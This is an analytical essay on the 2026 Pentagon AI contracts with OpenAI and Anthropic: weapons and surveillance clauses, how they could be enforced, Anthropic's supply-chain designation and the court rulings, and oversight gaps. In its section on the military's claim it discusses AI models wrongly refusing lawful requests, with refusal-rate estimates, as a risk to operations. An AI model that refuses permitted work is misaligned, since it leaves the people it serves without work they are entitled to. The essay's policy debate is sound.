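Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman also promised on X that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services, and that serving those agencies would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract. Neither of the added clauses contains this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract, since it would cut OpenAI's tools off from urgent intelligence work. As of 3 March, the parties had reportedly not yet signed the revision, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

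### Noticing and proving a breach

A company can enforce these clauses only if it learns that the customer has broken one. OpenAI may notice a suspicious request to its own service, but it probably cannot see the approval and strike records. For what it cannot see, it depends on the Pentagon to supervise itself through what the contract describes as "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

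In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, published a review that casts doubt on the description "well-established". The office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

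The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. They are a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage.

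Even if OpenAI learned that a drone had attacked object 117 before anyone reviewed it, the company would have to prove three things to show a breach of the weapons clause: that its model independently directed the weapon, that the weapon was autonomous, and that some law or policy required human control in that case. The Pentagon holds nearly all the evidence for the first two points and can classify it. It also wrote the policy relevant to the third. To show a breach of the surveillance clause, OpenAI would need evidence of an official's intent.

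Prohibitions on specific acts leave the company less to prove. If the contract forbade striking any object on the list without separate approval for that object, the company would only have to prove that object 117 had no such approval, though it would still need to see the records.

### Remedies

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract in response to a breach, "as with any contract". But government contracts differ from other contracts. Tillipman explains that under the ordinary procurement rules, the government can end a contract for its own convenience and direct changes to the work. A contractor who objects must usually keep performing the contract and claim relief afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act, and that relief is normally money. If a drone attacks an unreviewed target, the people nearby suffer the harm, and OpenAI may have almost no financial loss to claim for.

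OpenAI's agreement probably falls outside those rules. HigherGov, a contracts database, lists the company's 2025 award as an other transaction agreement whose possible end date the Pentagon has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The classified deal of 27 February seems to be an amendment to that award. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to such agreements, so any right to terminate, period for the Pentagon to correct a breach, or process for settling disputes exists only if the parties wrote it in. OpenAI has not published these terms, which may give it better or worse protection than an ordinary contractor gets.

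Termination is also a blunt remedy. OpenAI would have to withdraw its models from logistics and cyber defence to respond to one misused target list, and by then the strike would be over. The withdrawal might not take effect immediately, either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

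A company that controls its own service can act more quickly by letting a classifier block the use. But OpenAI's contract also permits all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the classifier blocked something lawful. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards but has not published the clause that grants it. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope depends on bargaining power, which OpenAI has only while the Pentagon prefers its models to the alternatives.

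### What leaving costs

The same bargaining power determines what happens to a company that enforces its terms or refuses to change them. Anthropic lost its military contracts and received the supply-chain designation, and it estimates the resulting loss of business at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It survived comfortably because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses. In October it signed a new discount agreement with the GSA, as Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon could hardly have taken the same risk.

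The threat to leave also weakens as the customer finds other suppliers. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon thus needed more than half a year to transition away from the first company to leave. A later departure would probably require a shorter transition, since several suppliers now have access. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

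### Terms that pass through Palantir

When an integrator stands between the AI company and the armed force, as Palantir does for users of Maven, the AI company may have no direct promise from the military to enforce. One agreement can set out Palantir's obligations to the Pentagon, and a separate commercial agreement its obligations to Anthropic. Tillipman warns that the developer's agreement with the government may not fully determine how forces use the model in the field.

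Suppose Anthropic's agreement with Palantir forbids fully autonomous weapons, and Palantir's agreement with the Pentagon permits any lawful use. An officer who connects the 200-object list to armed drones would not breach the Pentagon's agreement with Palantir. Anthropic might have a claim against Palantir, which did not launch the drones and may not have known about them. If Palantir had copied the prohibition into its agreement with the Pentagon, it could complain, but it would have to challenge a major customer on behalf of a supplier it can replace.

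An AI company can close this gap by requiring the integrator to pass on its restrictions word for word and to send it any record of a breach. It is not public whether Anthropic's agreement with Palantir included these requirements.

### The released contracts

Almost everything known about the Pentagon's agreements, apart from what the companies chose to publish, comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The heavily redacted documents cover the July 2025 awards to all four companies and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

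The documents show a closer partnership than the public dispute suggested. The companies were to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the extent of this work "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies say they placed on the military. But a company can work closely with a customer and still restrict what that customer does, and the documents do not show that any company dropped a restriction in return.

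The government removed the text that matters most for the question of enforcement, including the oversight section of OpenAI's February amendment and the descriptions of the deliverables it added later. OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, including no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He left out the condition about human control in the clause OpenAI published. Either the full contract is stricter than the excerpt, or he was describing it loosely.

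There is even less to compare for the other suppliers. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced more agreements for its classified networks, including one with Microsoft. *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Currier, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which the department says the companies accepted "any lawful use".

| Supplier | Public evidence of its terms for classified work | Not public |
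|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Clauses published on 28 February and 2 March; a redacted amendment | The full agreement, including oversight, disputes and termination |
| Google | The Pentagon's confirmation of a deal; redacted papers from 2025 | The classified agreement |
| xAI | The Pentagon's confirmation of a deal; redacted papers from 2025 | The classified agreement |
| Microsoft | The Pentagon's summary, "any lawful use" | The text of any clause |

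The summary does not prove that these companies accepted the same terms. OpenAI also agreed to all lawful purposes but added its own clauses, and Google or Microsoft may have done the same. However, the department's announcement, reproduced in Levin's *AI AND THE DOD*, expresses a shared belief in developers who "enable the full and effective use" of their products, which suggests that the suppliers did not secure many exceptions.

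### The case for contracts

Despite all this, a contract can set conditions that depend on facts outside the text, which neither a refusal nor a classifier can do. For example, the parties can agree that no strike may follow from the list of 200 objects unless a named officer has approved that object separately, after viewing an image less than 90 days old. They can also require the Pentagon to keep the approval records for five years and show a random sample to a cleared auditor. The Pentagon might refuse such terms, but the technology doesn't prevent them.

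Publishing terms helps too, even when the company has no practical way to sue. OpenAI added the language on purchased data within three days of releasing its first excerpt, after outsiders had pointed out the gap and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Tillipman reasonably objects to a chief executive amending military surveillance policy in social media posts. Still, the amended clause is better than the original, which nobody could have criticised if OpenAI had kept it secret.

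Contracting also gives a company a chance to refuse. Anthropic had no control over a model it had already delivered, but it could refuse to sign a new agreement, and the Pentagon had to plan to operate without Claude. Refusing does not undo a past strike, but it lets a company avoid supplying the next version for a use it opposes.

### The Pentagon's own terms for model behaviour

The Pentagon has shown how detailed a contract can be when the buyer wants to control a model's behaviour. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance on the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" principles, which come from a 2025 executive order. "Truth-seeking" means that a language model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that it should not manipulate its answers in favour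 of an ideology.

The guidance gives officials ready-made contract language. MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. Compliance is a material term, so the Pentagon can act against a supplier that fails to correct a violation. The duties extend to subcontractors, and officials may ask for documents on training, evaluations and safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that, under the White House budget office memo behind the guidance, refusing to correct violations is grounds for ending the contract for default. Under the same memo, companies that resell a model may have to disclose any classifiers and filters they add.

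How far this applies to military work is uncertain. The budget office's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Officials can also adapt the Pentagon's templates to each purchase. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports criticism that the language is broad enough for officials to apply it unevenly.

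The Pentagon can fairly answer that a buyer who specifies a product differs from a seller who restricts its use. An army that orders trucks with a certain axle does not let the truck maker decide where to drive them. But the guidance undermines the idea that model behaviour is too vague to put in a contract. "Ideological neutrality" is at least as hard to define as human review of a target, yet the Pentagon's lawyers have drafted terms to enforce it, with written notice, a deadline, a duty to produce documents and a route to termination.

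OpenAI's published clauses contain none of these. A matching weapons clause would let the company notify the Pentagon in writing that planning software appeared to be using unreviewed lists, and would give the Pentagon 15 business days to produce the approval records. This would be better than a bare right to terminate, but slow. At the pace of the first month of the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces would strike roughly 9,000 more targets before the answer was due. The clause could stop any of those strikes only if it let OpenAI suspend the service while it waited, and the Pentagon has said it would not accept a supplier that could switch off a model in the middle of an operation.

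## Who may set the limits

The Pentagon does not want a supplier that can switch off a model during an operation, and Anthropic does not want to supply a model for uses it considers unsafe. Both positions assume an answer to a more basic question about authority. There are four serious answers:

- The supplier may refuse uses that it considers unsafe.
- The armed forces decide, within the law, because a tool that might decline a lawful order endangers operations.
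- Congress should write the limits into a statute.
- Companies should have no part in settling a state's obligations.

Anthropic's refusal, and the Pentagon's response to it, put the supplier's claim and the military's claim before two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

### The supplier's claim

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Between December and early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses, which the government later had to file in court.

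As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises those emails, Amodei based the exceptions on what Anthropic knew about "how these particular models behave". He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

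This case is strongest for weapons. A company that has tested a model for months knows failure modes that a buyer may not, and setting limits based on them is no more a policy decision than rating a crane for ten tonnes. But the objection to using Claude in weapons would lapse if a later version became reliable enough, and the Pentagon could fairly ask to see the test results. The surveillance exception is harder to defend on engineering grounds. Over-collection is a technical fault, but whether the government should be able to analyse purchased data about Americans at all is a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority.

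Anthropic also argued on moral grounds that supplying Claude without these limits would contradict the values it was founded on. Few people disputed its right to refuse for that reason. Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". The main dispute was over whether a company may keep the business and attach conditions, and what the government may do to it if the two sides cannot agree.

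### The military's claim

The best argument for the armed forces is operational reliability. Thayer objects to a vendor of mission-critical software that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because commanders cannot plan around it. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit raised the same concern, warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

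Even rare refusals can matter when software calls a model many times. Suppose the planning software sends the 200 objects to the model one at a time, and the model has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly refusing each request. The chance that at least one object goes unassessed is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At a refusal rate of 1%, it is about 87%. Someone can resubmit the missing objects when there is time, but there may not be time during a missile attack, when a missing object could be the launcher.

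Elected governments are also accountable to voters for their wars, unlike software companies, and a supplier may lack the classified information that shows why a strike is lawful or urgent.

Michael gave the California court an example of what he feared. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. His memo of 2 March described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions. On her account, the phone call was an offer to relax those restrictions, since the forbidden use would otherwise have stayed forbidden. Her correction is fair, but a commander who urgently needed an exception would still have to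 call the supplier for permission.

However, the reliability argument is much stronger against trained refusals than against contract terms, because a commander who breaches a contract term still gets the target ranking, and the dispute with the supplier comes later. Removing refusals also does not make a model reliable, since a model that answers every request can still wrongly rank a grain lorry as the top target.

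Both sides based their arguments on the risk that Claude would be unreliable. The Pentagon worried that it would fail to act when it should, and Anthropic worried that it would act when it shouldn't. The usual precautions against either failure are testing and a second supplier, and the Pentagon would need both regardless of what Anthropic had signed.

### The question about the Maduro raid

Much of the Pentagon's distrust goes back to a remark an Anthropic executive made about Claude's part in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The executive made it after the raid, to a company that had supplied software for the operation. The court papers themselves do not name the operation, but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic put news reports into the record that identified it as the Maduro raid.

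The accounts differ on what the remark meant:

- According to the unnamed official who spoke to Axios, the executive put a disapproving question to Palantir. Anthropic denied this.
- Michael's memo of 2 March describes Anthropic's "leadership" as having questioned the use of its technology during active operations, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use.
- In a declaration on 17 March, Michael attributed the remark to a single unnamed executive.
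- Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Nobody disputes that he also told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to this one.

The courts interpreted this differently. Lin found that the record did not establish whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or its morality. She also found that Michael had identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. According to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit's majority referred to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as expected. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memo, because there was little to dispute if the contract clearly permitted the use.

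Someone at Anthropic probably did ask the integrator an awkward question. The evidence about its tone is an anonymous official's account and a company's denial, and both sides have an equal interest in the quarrel. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so asking the integrator was one of the few ways it could find out whether a customer was keeping to the contract. If such a question counts as evidence that a supplier is dangerous, suppliers risk losing business when they check whether customers are complying.

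The Pentagon can reply that a query about a live operation is different from a routine audit, because it suggests the supplier may balk next time. That would justify asking for an assurance, but Amodei had given one.

### The designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He did not claim that the models were insecure. He then set a deadline of 27 February and threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are odd together, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that Claude is essential to it.

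A little over an hour after President Trump announced the government-wide ban, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work that had nothing to do with defence. Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying this afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

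Until that week, the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the disputed restrictions were already in force.

The government argued in the California case that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. That argument rules out a charitable reading of Michael's email, in which the risk came from the missing contract term and a signature would have removed it. Lin took the argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing.

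### Two statutes, two answers

Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged one in the San Francisco district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit. The two laws' definitions look alike at first.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 response to attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
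| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does a restriction that the supplier states openly count? | No, according to Lin | Yes, according to the majority, when the supplier trains it into the model |
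| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts. An adversary that subverts a system hides what it is doing, whereas Anthropic had put its restrictions in a document and asked the customer to agree to them. The law's history supports her reading. The Senate committee behind it worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She added that if stubbornness in a negotiation could make a vendor a potential adversary, the statute would hardly limit the secretary.

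Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, and he read it as not requiring a bad motive. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes him as taking "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because the training controls what the product will do. RedState quotes him as calling this a "certainty" and not just a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions".

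Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", which imply ill will. According to the National Law Review, Katsas replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. The phrase "extract data" also slightly supports his reading, because it is in the same list without any word about motive.

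His reading is grammatically defensible but far too broad. Every developer arranges and controls what its model does by training it. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has been "manipulated" in this sense. The definition therefore covers almost every AI supplier, and the decision depends on the other tests in section 4713: whether the risk is significant, whether exclusion is necessary, and whether a less intrusive measure would do. Courts give a defence secretary wide discretion on those judgments.

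Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She wrote that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The majority's strongest reply concerns the stakes on each side. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Courts have good reasons to avoid running military procurement, but the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon told Lin that ordinary procurement powers would not address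 Anthropic's role as a subcontractor whose technology is used in other companies' products. She answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that existing rules already appear to address risky subcontractors.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning gives suppliers an incentive to write limits into contracts rather than build them into models, which is the opposite of what anyone who prefers working safeguards to promises would want. Claude fell within the definition because of a trained refusal. A restriction that exists only on paper leaves the product unchanged, so a cautious supplier might consider it safer. It would not be entirely safe, however, because the majority also relied on Anthropic being "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through training.

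### Speech, notice and the facts

The wording of the two statutes does not explain the whole disagreement. The courts also differed on the Constitution.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. Her evidence was that Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in a post, Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memo, and the ban had come the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's advocacy.

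Both motives were probably present, since Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same week. Lin asked the government to show that it would have treated a company that refused quietly the same way, and she was not persuaded. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. Her account is more convincing on this question, but the Pentagon may still have had a legitimate reason to change suppliers.

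Lin held that due process required giving Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before the designation. She saw no emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy each new model. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough to give prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. According to the petition, the court also treated some skipped procedural steps as harmless, reasoning that they would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

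Lin's ruling struck down both the designation and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute had authorised the order.

### Where the case stands

Lin had first blocked the government's measures on 26 March. That injunction restored the situation before 27 February but expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. Her August ruling made the result final in her court, but it has not brought Claude back into military work because the section 4713 order remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat that order as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology.

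On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic has the stronger argument, because a definition that covers trained refusals matters to every company that sells the government a language model.

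The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are some evidence of how the court tends to rule, but working out how often it reverses such rulings would also require counting the ones it left alone.

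Fifteen outside groups of lawyers, companies, advocates and former officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while only Thayer filed one supporting the government. Such briefs are easy to organise, so their number proves little. But one came from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, which shows that some people with military experience do not accept that a supplier's conditions endanger operations.

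### Leaving it to the military's own rules

If the armed forces are to set their own limits, it matters whether they follow them. In the GAO's October review, the most recent outside check, officials described four of the ten surveyed projects as inconsistent with the responsible-AI tenets and did not know whether anyone would monitor three of them after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if the GAO had chosen the ten at random, finding a problem in four of them would be consistent with a rate of about 12% to 74% across all projects, and finding it in three with about 7% to 65%. If the projects were not chosen at random, those ranges mean little. The answers also give only one official's view of each project, and an official who does not know whether monitoring will take place is not reporting that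 it won't.

The sample is still enough to refute a claim that every project follows the tenets. If the projects were drawn at random, the problem is also unlikely to be rare. If only 5% of projects were out of line, a sample of ten would include four or more of them about once in a thousand tries.

The report's better evidence comes from a complete count rather than a sample. Three of the oversight office's ten posts were filled, and three people cannot look closely at 300 projects. If each person spent 220 working days a year on nothing else, each project would get about two days.

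None of this shows that the Pentagon breaks the law. The tenets are separate from Directive 3000.09, and a project can neglect them and still comply with the law of war. The Pentagon can also point out that the GAO, which found these gaps, is part of public oversight. But the case for letting the military set the limits depends on internal checks that work without supplier oversight, and the office meant to run many of those checks was mostly unstaffed.

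This does little to support supplier control either. Anthropic cannot see who approves object 117, and adding restrictions to its usage policy would not fill the seven vacant posts.

### What a statute could add

The case for Congress setting the limits is partly about legitimacy and partly about reach. A statute would bind the armed forces whichever model they used, including an open-weight model with no supplier, while a contract binds them only in their use of one supplier's models. A statute would also stop a less scrupulous company from winning the work by offering fewer restrictions, and a defence secretary could not rewrite it as he can a directive.

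Unlike a contract, a statute would also narrow existing agreements that permit "any lawful use." If Congress prohibited strikes on targets that no person had approved, those agreements would stop permitting such strikes, and nobody would have to renegotiate them.

The Senate committee's provisions for the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the main annual law on military policy, now include an amendment on human control by Senator Mark Kelly. The provisions will bind nobody unless both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill, or Congress overrides a veto. The effect of any such provision on the 200-object list would depend as much on its exceptions and waivers as on its main rule.

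A rule that a person must approve each target before an attack would forbid the score-threshold arrangement. But like a minimum review time, it would face pressure for an exception covering incoming missiles and launchers about to fire. Some of the 200 objects are launchers, so the exception could cover much of the list.

A waiver raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the defence secretary could suspend the rule in an emergency and had to tell Congress within 48 hours. At the pace of the first month of the war with Iran, forces could strike about 860 more targets before the notice was due. Congress could limit this power by making each waiver expire after a few days without a vote to extend it. A secretary would correctly object that fighting does not stop while Congress votes, and waivers tend to stay broad for that reason.

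Congress is also slow, and it legislates about technology it cannot foresee. When it passed Section 4713 in 2018, few legislators were probably thinking about a chatbot that declines requests. Eight years later, federal judges could not agree on whether the word "manipulate" in that section covered such a chatbot.

### What a statute cannot verify

The Anthropic litigation suggests that a legal duty to consider alternatives does not ensure that anyone considers them. Before a secretary uses section 3252, Congress requires him to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also send congressional committees a discussion of the alternatives he considered. Hegseth made the written determination, then sent the committees six identical notices that did not discuss alternatives. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that anyone had examined any alternatives.

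He had written the required sentence without doing the required thinking. An officer who has to certify that she reviewed object 117 could do the same and still comply with a statute that requires only her signature.

The missing analysis came to light because Anthropic had a strong financial reason to sue, good lawyers, and a court that could order the government to produce its file. The people near a mistaken strike usually have none of these. Even when someone sues, the outcome is uncertain, because the D.C. Circuit was prepared to overlook missing steps under the other statute.

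A law on human control would therefore need its own means of inspection. Congress could require the same audit of approval records that a supplier might ask for in a contract, let GAO staff with security clearances pick the sample, and withhold money if the Pentagon refused. The Vanguard USA mentions another approach, a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. These reports would help with faults suppliers can see, such as a model that misbehaves in testing, but a supplier with no access to prompts or strike records would have little to report about a target that nobody reviewed.

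### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that companies should not decide a state's obligations at all, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that they may.

This argument has considerable merit. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants belongs to the state and its forces, and they owe it to people who have no part in the contract. A supplier cannot waive that duty, and a department does not discharge it by accepting a supplier's red line. Negotiation also makes the protection depend on which company happens to hold the contract, how badly the Pentagon needs its model, and whether the chief executive is willing to lose the business. The safety of residents in a district with 200 marked objects should not depend on which company supplied the ranking.

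Her objection applies to OpenAI's agreement as much as to Anthropic's exceptions. OpenAI described its deal as a collaboration with the democratic process, but voters cannot read most of it. The objection also applies to the Pentagon, which chose to settle these questions in procurement talks rather than ask Congress for a rule.

The usual reply is that somebody had to act because Congress had not legislated and the Pentagon was pressing to allow every lawful use, and that Anthropic's refusal at least made the argument public. Someone who holds Khlaaf's position can welcome that but would still see the refusal as a stopgap. A company that wins such a negotiation protects people from only one model, and only for as long as its contract lasts.

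A company that agrees with her still has to decide whether to sell to a force that will accept no conditions. Declining to sell is a decision about the company's own conduct and does not change the state's duties. Anthropic made that kind of decision when it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The contract terms that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated went further, because they tried to define when a government may watch its citizens or let a machine choose a target. Someone the public can remove should write those definitions, and an inspector should be able to open the strike records.
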